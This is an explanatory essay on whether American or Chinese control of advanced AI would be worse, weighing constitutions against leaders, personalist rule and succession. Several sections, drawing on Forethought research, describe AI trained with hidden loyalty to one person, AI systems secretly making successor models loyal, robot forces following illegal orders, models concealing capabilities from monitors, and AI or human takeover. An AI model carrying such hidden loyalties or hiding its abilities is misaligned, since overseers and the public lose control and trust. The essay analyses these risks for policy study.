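# Personalist rule, leader succession and key-person risk in American and Chinese control of AI

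## Regimes, leaders and the command of advanced AI

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and people have long debated which of the two the rest of the world should want to be ahead. Most compare the political systems, a constitutional democracy and a one-party state, while others compare the leaders. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds top human experts in the work on which political and military power depends. If one government gained a decisive lead in it, would the country's constitution or its current leader determine how it was used?

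Tomás B. (2025), a citizen of neither the US nor China, asked why people assume without argument that American artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most mental work, would be better than Chinese AGI. The post, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party and USG the US government.) Dozens of replies followed, and in June 2026 another LessWrong post, *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, reopened the argument.

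The comparison depends on the assumption that whoever builds such an AI can make it do what they want. Tomás B. granted this only for the sake of argument, and several replies doubted it. If the builders lose control of the AI, their country's constitution and president make little difference.

### The terms

A regime is the set of lasting rules and bodies that decide who governs and how, as distinct from whoever holds office now. When Islamist gunmen killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from his inner circle, succeeded him and the regime survived. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, use that case to introduce their records of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They found that autocratic regimes tend to outlast their leaders, since only about 45 per cent of leadership changes brought the regime down, and fewer than a quarter led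 to democracy. But they judge survival by who is eligible to rule and whose interests count, so a regime can survive on that measure while its policy reverses, as China's did between Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping.

A constraint is a person, body or rule that can stop or reverse a leader's decision in practice. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills, and he gave them back. A written constitution is poor evidence of whether a leader is constrained in practice. Geddes and colleagues note that two dictatorships can have the same formal institutions even though the officers around one ruler can restrain him and nobody around the other can.

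Under personalist rule, one leader, rather than a party, army or set of laws, controls appointments, policy and the security forces. Libya under Muammar Qaddafi is the standard example.

Key-person risk is a business term for the danger that an organisation's conduct depends so heavily on one individual that his character, errors or departure decide the outcome. Open Risk Manual's *Key Person Risk* lists two ways this can hurt an investment firm whose clients stay because of one star manager: he leaves, or he stays but stops behaving as expected. A ruler who stays in command while his judgement fails is as much a key-person risk as one who leaves, though discussion of ageing rulers dwells on departure. FM magazine's *How to manage key-person risk* counts the problem among the hardest risks to mitigate, and the obvious remedy, grooming a deputy, is more dangerous for a ruler than for a firm.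 Political scientists call the ruler's problem the succession dilemma, because naming an heir creates a rival, while naming none risks a struggle when he goes.

Executive aggrandizement occurs when an elected leader weakens the checks on their own power step by step, often by legal means. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, contrasts it with the older "executive coup", in which a president suspends the constitution all at once. Her main example is Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a 2010 referendum on a package of constitutional changes, one of which let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave his justice minister power over the bodies that appoint and discipline judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts. The process is hard to oppose because each step had a vote or a lawful decree behind it, so the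 leader can say that the people asked for it. Brookings' *Democratic erosion*, which applies the term to the United States, also counts interference with the independence of the civil service as executive aggrandizement.

Lock-in occurs when a set of values or a distribution of power becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses Stalin as an example. If he had been able in the 1950s to train an AI that closely imitated him, and to staff the Politburo, police and army with copies, his regime might have lasted indefinitely unless outsiders intervened. The essay takes a more exact definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of society locks in at a given moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain after it. One country's victory over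 another could count even if the winner's government kept changing for centuries, as long as the victory ruled out most of the futures that had been possible.

### The offices

China has a party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, and the party controls the state. The party's general secretary holds the most powerful office in the country. He convenes the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, which makes the most important decisions. Below it are the wider Politburo, with about two dozen members, and the Central Committee, with about two hundred full members. Formally, a party congress elects the Central Committee every five years, and the Central Committee elects the Politburo, its Standing Committee and the general secretary. In practice, the top leaders choose the candidates beforehand and the larger body approves them. As a result, the general secretary has helped select most members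 of the Central Committee, the body with the formal power to replace him.

China's state president is the head of state, but the post carries little power of its own. It is the only one of Xi Jinping's three main offices that ever had a constitutional term limit, which the legislature removed in 2018. The Central Military Commission (CMC), by contrast, commands the armed forces. The constitution makes its chairman responsible for its decisions, so he does not need to win a vote among its members. Deng Xiaoping led China through most of the 1980s as CMC chairman, while other men served as general secretary and president.

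Xi, who is 73, became general secretary and chairman of the party's Central Military Commission in November 2012 and state president in March 2013. He still holds all three posts. The next party congress is due in 2027.

The American president is head of state, head of government and commander-in-chief at once. The constitution divides the power to check him among several bodies. Congress, made up of the House of Representatives and the Senate, writes the laws and approves federal spending. It can override a president's veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and remove him if a majority of the House impeaches him and two-thirds of the Senate convicts. The Senate also confirms judges and senior officials. Federal courts can declare a president's order unlawful, and their judges serve for life. The fifty states have their own legislatures, courts and police, and they run elections, including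 presidential ones.

Donald Trump is 80. He served as president from January 2017 to January 2021 and returned to office on 20 January 2025. His current term ends on 20 January 2029, and the 22nd Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. If he dies or resigns before his term ends, Vice President J. D. Vance becomes president. Voters choose a new House and about a third of the Senate on 3 November 2026.

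These American constraints are real, but each depends on people willing to uphold it. Court rulings constrain a president only if officials obey them. When the president's party holds the majority in Congress, Congress will check him only if some members of his own party vote against him. The limits on a leader's power therefore depend in large part on how firmly he controls his party, in Washington as in Beijing.

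### Personal power as a matter of degree

Early work classified dictatorships by type, such as personalist or party rule. Under that scheme, China is simply a party regime. Later researchers treated these types as traits that can coexist. Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, used historical data on dozens of features of dictatorships to estimate separate scales for party dominance, military rule and personalism, each of which can change from year to year. A country can thus have a dominant party and a leader who increasingly dominates the party. To assess a leader's dominance, scholars examine whether he controls promotions in the party and the security forces, whether he personally commands those bodies, and whether he created them.

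Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021), in *Personalism in Democracies*, carried the idea over to elected governments. They describe personalism as dominance of politics by a single individual, often at the expense of rules and institutions. China under Xi is their example of a formerly collegial autocracy that has become more personal, and the United States under Trump appears among the democracies where observers feared something similar. The authors then built an index for the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020. It treats personalism as a hidden quantity, θ, which they infer for each leader in each year from ten observable items, using the equation

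E(Y) = g(δ + βθ)

Here Y is the value of one item, such as whether the leader founded the party that backed him. The term δ reflects how common that answer is among leaders, and β reflects how sharply the item separates more from less personalist leaders. The function g adapts the equation to yes-or-no items or scales. The two most informative items were the leader's years of experience in an established party (β = 2.52) and whether he had created his own party (β = 2.46). Personalism rose over the period, and higher scores were associated with more polarisation and a greater chance of democratic erosion.

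Eight of the index's ten items describe a leader's career before he took office. The two that can change afterwards, how far the party serves as his personal vehicle and how far his government portrays him as extraordinary, carry much less weight (0.75 and 0.63). Frantz and colleagues also deliberately left out how a leader treats courts, the legislature and the press, because they wanted to test whether personalism predicts attacks on those institutions. As a result, an American president could do a good deal to weaken the checks on his power while his score barely moved. Nor can an American score from this index be compared with a Chinese score from the scales for dictatorships to determine which leader has more personal power, so a fair comparison has to examine each constraint separately.

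There is some evidence that the degree of personalism matters for how countries fare. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared economic growth in democracies, institutionalised autocracies and personalist autocracies, using eight sets of GDP figures, eight ways of classifying autocracies and six measures of personalism. Wherever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in the personalist ones. This evidence concerns growth rather than the command of AI, but a comparison that lumps all autocracies together, or treats China as the same kind of state under every leader, probably misses relevant differences.

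### Three views and four questions

One view is that a country with elections, independent courts and a free press will make better use of advanced AI over time than a one-party state, whoever holds office. A reply to Tomás B. argued that American voters, judges and journalists might stop someone who tried to use an early AI to concentrate power. Another said that the United States will get a couple of chances to change direction before the long-term future is settled, and China might get none. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise bases its comparison on the party rather than on individual leaders.

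A rival view is that the comparison should be between Xi, Trump and their likely successors as individuals, because advanced AI would carry out the orders of those in office when it arrived. One commenter expected both governments to take control of AI projects as the technology matured, tried to imagine the decisions Trump and Xi would make, and found the prospect "quite negative either way". The same commenter thought the best argument for America was that someone more ethical would replace Trump in under four years. That argument relies on the electoral calendar, which is part of the political system, and this suggests that judging the leaders is hard to separate from judging the systems.

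The remaining view is that neither should be trusted, because command of such an AI could free any leader from any constitution, and so whoever is in command must be limited. A further reply argued that a group controlling a superhuman AI would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in its own country, and that the checks democracy depends on would fail.

People who hold these views differ partly in their values. They also disagree about the facts: whether leaders matter, how personalist each government now is, who could command the AI, and whether AI would make a leader's preferences last.

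Comparing Xi's character with Trump's is a waste of effort if institutions and circumstances mostly determine what states do. If individual leaders do make a difference, they may make it everywhere or mainly where constraints on them are weak. In the latter case, the leader would matter more in whichever country constrains its leader less, and someone who trusts the American system could accept that finding without discomfort.

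That depends in turn on the current state of each government. Trusting the American system requires that its constraints still bind this president in 2026, and their having bound earlier presidents is only indirect evidence that they do. The more personal Xi's rule has become, the less the party's record under earlier leaders helps predict what an AI under Beijing's command would do.

Companies, not the offices described above, build AI, and people replying to Tomás B. disagreed sharply about whether the American government could control them. Some expected the heads of American laboratories to make the decisions whatever the White House wanted, while others thought those executives would give in as soon as state agents showed up. Several took for granted that Xi can veto anything a Chinese company does. If a president cannot direct the most capable systems, his character matters less and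 that of a few executives matters more.

Every past leader has died, retired or lost power, and Forethought describes death as a natural brake on how long any set of values or power structure persists. Someone who trusts the system relies on death or an election to limit the damage a bad leader can do. If AI could carry out a leader's wishes after his death or keep him in power indefinitely, who happened to hold office when it arrived would matter far more than in any earlier contest between great powers.

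## The case for trusting a political system over its current leader

People who would rather judge systems than leaders point out that leaders are temporary. Geddes and colleagues found that most autocratic regimes survive a change of ruler, and the American constitution has remained in force through every change of president. But a regime that outlasts its leaders can keep repeating their mistakes, so the case for trusting it also depends on whether people inside it can find and undo a leader's errors.

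In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner bases his argument mainly on error correction, rather than on Americans having better values. He writes that he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and he would sooner put his faith in "error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption". Even a decent leader who could permanently lock in his values would probably lock in some bad ones. A country that can reverse its decisions loses less when it chooses badly. Because the argument doesn't depend on a wise president, people who distrust the current one can accept it.

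In the interview *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also said that the American system, at least in theory, "can survive a leader who is not up to snuff". He was responding to his guest, Victor Shih, who studies China's political elite at the University of California, San Diego. Shih had said that Xi probably comes to meetings better prepared than American leaders do.

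### The American version

The argument starts with regular elections, which let a dissatisfied majority remove the party in power without its consent. Americans elect a House every two years and a president every four. One reply in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* expected this to give America a couple of chances to change direction. If AI wrecked ordinary people's economic position, it suggested, voters might push the country towards a state-paid basic income while politicians went on praising capitalism, much as China adopted markets after Mao but kept its socialist vocabulary. China's turn to markets shows that a one-party state can also reverse course, but it had to wait until Mao died, 27 years after he took power.

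Voters can only punish errors they hear about, so they depend on courts and the press to expose them. Another commenter in the thread feared that under Chinese control the world would be less likely to learn of "warning shots", accidents bad enough to alarm people but small enough to survive, and cited the Chinese government's suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19 as a precedent. American AI workers have also objected publicly to their employers' decisions. Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several researchers left OpenAI over its safety policies. The person who listed these cases asked whether anyone at a Chinese laboratory had done the same, and nobody in the discussion gave an example. Someone objected that the leading laboratories publish little wherever they are, so the two countries are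 "equally opaque". That may be right about research papers, but an American engineer can resign and call a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer who did so would risk prison.

The next step in the argument is divided power, which Aschenbrenner defends in *IV. The Project*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will take charge of the leading laboratories in some form, perhaps through defence contracts, and he thinks it should, "regardless of the Administration". He thinks the alternative is a few chief executives with the power to overthrow the government. He calls his reasoning "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who trusted institutions with a long record over newly designed ones. He argues that courts, laws, and generals who refuse illegal orders have held for hundreds of years, whereas the special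 governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed at their first test. (He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had him back within days.) The American military could already seize power or kill nearly every civilian in the country, and it does neither. This restraint is the best evidence for the American version of the case, because the military could have ended the country's democracy at any time in living memory.

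The last step concerns moral views, and the Effective Altruism Forum essay on a CCP-dominated future argues it after making substantial concessions. Its author, who is not American, tentatively expects average welfare under such a future to be "fairly high". If everyone knew the party was impossible to overthrow, it would have less reason to police speech, since small drones could stop the few people who turned violent. A very capable AI might also plan better than human central planners did, and avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial drive, which ended in mass famine. The author adds that entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control, and is far from confident that this one would.

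These concessions depend on an unusual way of weighing harms. The author calls the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans deeply tragic but gives it little weight, because trillions of people might live later and few of them would belong to minorities. The author grants that anyone who values human rights for their own sake will find the picture considerably worse.

The author thinks a CCP-led future would lack further moral improvement. Over the past few centuries, people extended moral concern to peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and the author's impression is that most of this began in the West. If the best values are still undiscovered, a society that argues openly is more likely to find them than one ruled by a few party leaders. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but is far more liberal, which suggests that the obstacle is the party's system of government, not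 Chinese culture. A reply in the thread supported this with a study by Christian Welzel (2011), who compared survey data from 87 countries and found that support for personal autonomy, gender equality and free expression rose with education and access to knowledge. Once he accounted for those, the gap between Asia and the West disappeared.

The claim about moral progress is still an impression, and commenters on the essay disputed it. One said that belief in eternal divine punishment, which the author would presumably reject, is also more prominent in the West. A researcher replied with a survey of about a thousand people across several countries, in which roughly 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14 per cent of Americans consistently endorsed making some people suffer forever. The researcher warned that online surveys about such abstract questions are unreliable. Even if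 the figures are accurate, such a small gap would be weak evidence about which country's morals would improve faster over centuries.

Part of the case for an American lead depends on how large the lead would be, not on democracy. Aschenbrenner argues that a country two years ahead could pause to make its AI safe, while one two months ahead would have to rush. The Effective Altruism Forum essay makes a similar argument, that because the United States is already ahead, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow and both sides would race. By that reasoning, the world should want whichever country is ahead to have a large lead, though the essay expresses doubt that the Americans would use theirs to slow down.

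Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also wants democracies to be ahead in AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the best American ones in early 2025, he wrote that limits on chip exports to China had become "even more existentially important", a line that Schneider quotes above an interview with him for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The critical essay *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* quotes one of his reasons, that China is "currently autocratic and operates a high-tech surveillance state". But the central demand of *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The Decoder also reports that his main worry about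 autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button", meaning that too few people would have to agree before someone used them.

In the same essay, Amodei still sides with democracies and advocates using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". In May 2026 Anthropic continued to hold that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position because it competes with Chinese developers and has a $200 million Pentagon contract, and its critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition. But by attaching his condition, Amodei accepts that a democracy with powerful AI could stop behaving like one, a possibility missing from Aschenbrenner's "regardless of the Administration".

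### Whether elections and courts would still bind

Aschenbrenner's account of a Chinese victory undermines his reasons for trusting Washington. He writes that a dictator with superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, could command robotic soldiers and police "programmed to be perfectly obedient" and would no longer need to fear coups or revolts. Yet the safeguards he relies on in America include generals who refuse illegal orders. The record of hundreds of years that he cites covers only human armies, and an American robot army would have no such generals.

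Others who want America to stay ahead have seen the difficulty. *Liberty by Design*, which treats the race with China as existential, warns that automating the military and the executive branch without also upgrading the checks on them could hand leaders so much power that Americans "may never be free again". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to run a national programme, likewise concludes that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this". *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* takes the argument furthest. It imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and that the head of the training programme decides to seize power. If whoever controls the system can defeat any opposition, an order from the president to arrest him achieves nothing. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

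One defence against a seizure of power is that it needs accomplices. A participant in the thread thought that a company's leaders would need a team of first-rate researchers who were all willing to commit a serious crime, trusted one another not to defect, and kept the plan from the state, which sounds close to impossible. Another participant replied that the researchers could be AI systems, which an executive could order to make later systems secretly loyal to him. The defence therefore holds as long as people do the essential work, which laboratories are trying to automate.

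The case for the courts and the press also assumes that outsiders can see what is going on, and the secrecy of the government project that Aschenbrenner recommends would make this harder. To keep out Chinese spies, he would move the core researchers to a secure site, monitor them constantly and restrict their freedom to leave. He acknowledges that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. As a remedy, he proposes giving Congress a role and perhaps having the Senate confirm the project's key officials. These are real checks, but a senator who votes to confirm an official learns much less about the work than a disaffected engineer knows.

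The strength of this case may depend most on how quickly AI advances. Aschenbrenner expects rapid self-improvement of AI to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030, and he thinks a lead of only months could decide a military contest. On that timetable, only one presidential election, in November 2028, remains before the decisive period. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) opens by contrasting slow political institutions with AI, which within four years went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If AI's power grows over ten or fifteen years, Americans get several chances to replace a president who misuses it. But if most of the change comes within one term, the system's ability to correct its leaders depends on what that term's president allows, so trusting the system requires trusting that president.

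Elections also correct only the mistakes that voters care about. One participant in the thread complained that people who call Chinese AGI worse seldom say for whom. Billions of people who can't vote in American elections would live with the results of an American lead. Another participant, who much prefers American ideals, worried that Americans' belief in them as universal truths makes worldwide domination by one power more likely, whereas a Chinese AI might leave foreigners to their own philosophies. China's domestic repression is good evidence of how it would treat people it came to rule, but weaker evidence of how many it would try to rule. American courts and newspapers do sometimes protect foreigners, but a president who harms only foreigners is much less likely to lose votes for it.

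### The Chinese version

The argument for trusting China's system starts from the party's fear of losing power, a trait that most outsiders dislike. Shih told Patel that the party is very afraid that someone, perhaps even one of its own members, will use AI to take that power away. He pointed to a Davos speech in which Ding Xuexiang, the Standing Committee member who then oversaw science and technology, said that China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Shih concluded that, for the party, "developing the brakes is just as important as developing the AI itself". He expected the party to place people in every agency and company that used advanced AI, with the job of stopping the AI if necessary. He was "all but certain" that DeepSeek's headquarters already had someone who could pull the plug. He inferred this from the presence of such teams at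 every major Chinese internet company and did not claim to have seen one at DeepSeek.

The June 2026 LessWrong post on whether a Chinese win would be much worse builds on this interview. Its author had assumed that a repressive party must not win, then saw that the party's repressiveness might instead count in its favor. If the main danger is an AI that escapes human control, a government obsessed with control has a strong motive to prevent it, and that motive looks stronger the more power-hungry one thinks the party is. A reply to Tomás B. had made the same point about autocrats in general, who fear any opposition and would see a superintelligence as a powerful opponent. The LessWrong post contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which the American government acts only after a whistleblower leaks a memo about a dangerous model. The post's author argues that the close official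 supervision in that story's hopeful ending is close to normal practice in China.

The post also offers evidence that Beijing accepts slower AI progress to pursue other aims. In mid-2026 it was refusing Nvidia's H200 chips, although Washington had lifted its ban on their sale, because it wanted a domestic chip industry. It was also publicising court rulings that protected workers whom companies wanted to replace with AI, which makes AI less profitable to adopt. It did this even though private investment in AI in China was only $12.4 billion in 2025, against $285.9 billion in the United States. But this doesn't show that Beijing is cautious about runaway AI, because, as the author acknowledges, a government that did not expect superintelligence soon would also put its chip industry first. Aschenbrenner grants that the party might decide AI threatens it and impose stifling rules, but he "wouldn't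 count on it".

This version of the argument gives no reason to prefer China if AI is obedient. A party that fears losing power will restrain an AI it cannot command, but it will use an obedient one to keep power permanently. The LessWrong post accepts this, and its author, a citizen of an American ally, would probably prefer an American win in that case. People therefore have a reason to prefer the Chinese system if they think AI's builders will probably lose control of it, and the American system if they think the builders will keep control.

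### Whether the party decides and hears bad news

The party can restrain its leader only if it makes the decisions, and Shih's account of how Beijing works gives reason to doubt that it does. The Politburo Standing Committee used to settle the main questions. Its members were nominally equal in rank, so they argued and sometimes overturned the general secretary's position. Xi moved most decisions into "leading small groups", committees for particular policy fields in which nearly everyone else is his junior. Officials give him a briefing book with the options before each meeting, and the option he chooses in effect becomes law. Shih told Patel that one other member might hold similar formal rank, but nobody would dare to disagree. Politburo members once had some freedom within their own fields, but Xi now purges those who stall.

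A participant in the thread argued that China's system has its own checks, because the masses will force the party back on track if a leader becomes an unpopular dictator, as rebels once did to emperors who had lost the "mandate of heaven". That check works slowly and does great harm, and it disappears if AI-run police can put down any revolt.

The Chinese version also depends on officials reporting bad news upward, and the evidence that they do is more mixed. Shih sees many channels through which experts reach the leadership. Professors who lecture to the Politburo face unscripted questions, for example, and he thinks those sessions have substance. He blamed failures such as keeping the zero-COVID policy for far too long less on ignorance than on the party's habit of putting its power first, even when a better policy would not have threatened its survival. Technical knowledge probably reaches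 Xi, but advice against something he is known to want probably does not, and Shih says that Xi personally wants to win the technological contest with the United States.

The safeguards may also respond to the wrong danger. When Patel asked what would make officials shut an AI down, Shih's first example was one that produced material about Falun Gong, the banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. Staff who watch for forbidden content would catch that at once, but they might miss a model that satisfied the censors on Tiananmen Square and concealed what else it could do.

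The LessWrong post, which draws a comparison to Chernobyl, predicts that monitors in such a system will ignore a problem or patch it over, since nobody wants to be known as a troublemaker. An American engineer who discovers that a model is hiding its abilities can go to a newspaper if the company will not listen. A Chinese engineer has to speak "up" rather than "out", to a monitor who may not understand the problem and whose superiors know that Xi wants to win. If the warning reaches Xi intact, he can halt the work with one order, but if he wants to continue, nobody else in the party is likely to stop him.

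## The case for judging the person who would give the orders

Xi can settle policy alone, but he needs engineers, officials and soldiers to carry out his decisions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) starts from the premise that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers supply force, civil servants run the government and workers produce the country's wealth. Any of them can refuse, desert or strike, so a ruler has to keep enough of them willing. Advanced AI could do their jobs. If a ruler's army, ministries and factories ran on AI that obeyed him, he would no longer need anyone's cooperation, and his personal wishes would matter more than those of any ruler in history.

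### Ruling without other people

A leader could escape this dependence openly, by having the government buy AI that puts his orders first. Human staff have their own loyalties, and a leader must earn and keep their support, but developers could train an AI to be loyal to one person. Davidson and his co-authors expect pressure to build AI that follows the law, but describe how that pressure could fail. In their military example, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry because of tension with a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots.

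An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the public while advancing one person's interests. Forethought thinks the heads of AI projects are the people most likely to arrange this, and warns that testing might not reveal the loyalty.

Even if no AI had a misplaced loyalty, a few people could gain a great deal of power by keeping the most capable systems to themselves. Only a handful of organisations build the leading models, and an executive or official could cite security as a reason to restrict access further. Whoever had the best AI would get better strategic and legal advice than any opponent. That would help someone planning a coup, or an elected leader who relied on executive aggrandizement instead and wanted to find the weak points in a constitution.

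All of this requires AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, when Forethought published the study. The dangers from open and hidden loyalty also require governments or armies to hand essential work to AI. According to the study, early preparation by developers and governments could make the risk very low. Without it, the study says, someone could seize power in a democracy or an autocracy and then replace even his closest allies. Unlike past dictators, he would not have to keep his generals and party bosses content.

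When the Supreme Court told Truman to give back the steel mills, he and his officials complied. If AI did the officials' work and obeyed the president, he could ignore the same ruling. The informal restraints on a Chinese leader would fail in the same way, since they also depend on colleagues and officers whose help he needs. As both sets of restraints weakened, the two systems would become more alike, and what happened would depend more on who the two leaders were.

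An exchange in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* shows how much the case for America relies on its people. One participant objected that a defender of the United States kept citing the values of ordinary Americans while judging China by its leaders. The defender replied that this was fair, because a free people's culture restrains its president, and even Trump's most loyal subordinates had absorbed constitutional principles from the society they grew up in. That may well be true of his current subordinates, but an AI in the same jobs would have whatever principles its developers gave it.

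Another person in the thread went further, saying that it was hard to predict what a superintelligence would be like from a country's political system, because neither the Chinese nor the American system was designed for a world that contains one. They thought "contingencies of culture and individual psychology" might matter more.

But a leader can't replace everyone at once. While he is installing obedient AI, he still needs people to buy it, connect it and defend the decision in court, and they can refuse. The premise therefore makes character more important, but constitutions still matter. How much each matters depends on how likely the constraints are to hold.

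### Two invented countries

Some simple arithmetic shows how that balance works. Suppose that country A develops advanced AI, and that the constraints on its leader then hold with probability 0.6. On a scale from 0 to 100, the outcome for the world is worth 80 if they hold and 20 if the leader decides alone. The expected value is

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56

Country B has weaker constraints, which hold with probability only 0.1, but a better leader. The outcome there is also worth 80 if the constraints hold, but it is worth 50 if the leader decides alone:

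0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 50 = 53

A comes out slightly ahead, although everyone would rather have B's leader. If p is the probability that A's constraints hold, A's expected value is 20 + 60p, which is less than B's 53 when p is below 0.55. Two people could therefore agree about both leaders and about how B works, yet prefer different countries because one thinks A's courts and legislature have a 60 per cent chance of constraining its leader and the other thinks the chance is 50 per cent.

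AI that could replace soldiers and officials would probably make constraints less reliable in both countries. This would hurt A more, because A relies on them more. If AI cut both probabilities by a tenth, to 0.54 for A and 0.09 for B, B would move ahead by 52.7 to 52.4. If AI removed the constraints altogether, B would lead by 50 to 20.

Expected values can also obscure the worst outcome, which matters most to a cautious person. Even at the original figures, A has a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth 20, while B's outcome is never worth less than 50. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome would therefore choose B.

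### How people compare Xi and Trump

Few people who make this comparison say what they look for in a leader, but one commenter in the thread suggested three criteria: a humane outlook, not being a psychopath and not being "a destructive idiot".

The commenter called Xi "a mixed bag". He seems to believe sincerely in some of the socialist ideal of equality, and the commenter credited him with campaigns against corruption and extreme poverty. But the commenter faulted him for the repression of Hong Kong, Tibet and above all Xinjiang, where Beijing describes its measures as counter-terrorism and job training. Xi also seemed oddly unconcerned about his people's everyday hardship. He opposes what he calls "welfarism", tells young people to "eat bitterness", and during downturns prefers spending on strategic industries to helping households buy more. The commenter gave Trump "maybe only 1 or 1.5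 points out of three" but still preferred America for its checks and elections.

This comparison of the two men is uneven. The commenter listed policies for and against Xi without giving him a number, but gave Trump one without listing any evidence. Much of the evidence about Xi concerns what the Chinese government did, and poverty in China had been falling for decades before he took office. Trump's supporters could answer that Americans elected him again after watching him govern for four years.

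In June 2026, a commenter on the LessWrong post about a Chinese victory accepted that a superintelligence controlled by the Chinese Communist Party "may not be worse" than a nationalised American one under the Trump administration, provided the Chinese system was corrigible, meaning that it would let the people in charge correct it or shut it down. But the commenter expected the next American administration to be less bad, and would trust the heads of American AI companies more than the party. Another commenter doubted that those companies could prevent nationalisation as they approached superintelligence.

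A participant in the earlier thread, from outside the United States, wanted instead to compare how much each leader cares about people in other countries, and wasn't sure that Trump cares more about them than the Chinese Communist Party does. People with no vote in either country have the most reason to ask about a leader's character.

### The kind of person who takes power

A leader who gained total power might be worse than leaders in general. Davidson (2025) makes this argument in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, while comparing takeover by a person with takeover by an AI. He expects future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for behaving well. He adds that the people willing to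 take over are probably less moral than average, and that people vary enormously in how moral they are.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose that one leader in ten is ruthless, and that 80 per cent of ruthless leaders would seize total power if they had the chance, compared with 5 per cent of other leaders. Out of 1,000 leaders who get the chance, 80 ruthless ones and 45 others would seize power. Ruthless leaders would then make up 64 per cent of those who seized power, compared with 10 per cent of all the leaders.

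Davidson thinks that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how far they respect the law, property and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on their long-term goals. A person with generous plans for humanity might seize power to carry them out. On this view, even if a usurper's professed ideals were sincere, they would be little comfort, because he would have shown that he is willing to override everyone who disagrees.

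He also thinks people are more likely than AI to act from revenge or sadism, and to make enormous mistakes unless they take an AI's advice. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

His argument is a reason to expect worse of anyone who would seize total power, but it gives no reason to prefer either Xi or Trump. It applies less to a leader who acquires that power without seizing it, for instance because the army happened to buy obedient robots during his term. In the invented countries, A's leader can decide alone only by breaking constraints that usually hold, so the figure of 20 should describe the sort of person who would break them. B's leader meets so little resistance that we can infer less about him from the fact that he decides alone.

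Reaching high office in the first place may also favour the wrong people, according to Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They focus on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with little regard for morality.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration.
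- Psychopathy: callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt or empathy.
- Sadism: taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

These traits tend to occur together, and everyone has them to some degree. Althaus and Baumann call people "malevolent" only if they have very high levels of at least some of these traits. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin turned on his friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and biographers report that Mao enjoyed watching torture. The committees of the Chinese Communist Party, which Xi now leads, did not stop Mao.

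People with these traits might be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders. Narcissists and Machiavellians often want power badly, and a talent for manipulation helps them get it. Althaus and Baumann expect that such a person with advanced AI would be more reckless about safety and more willing to make threats. They think the worst possibility is a malevolent dictator who could never be removed.

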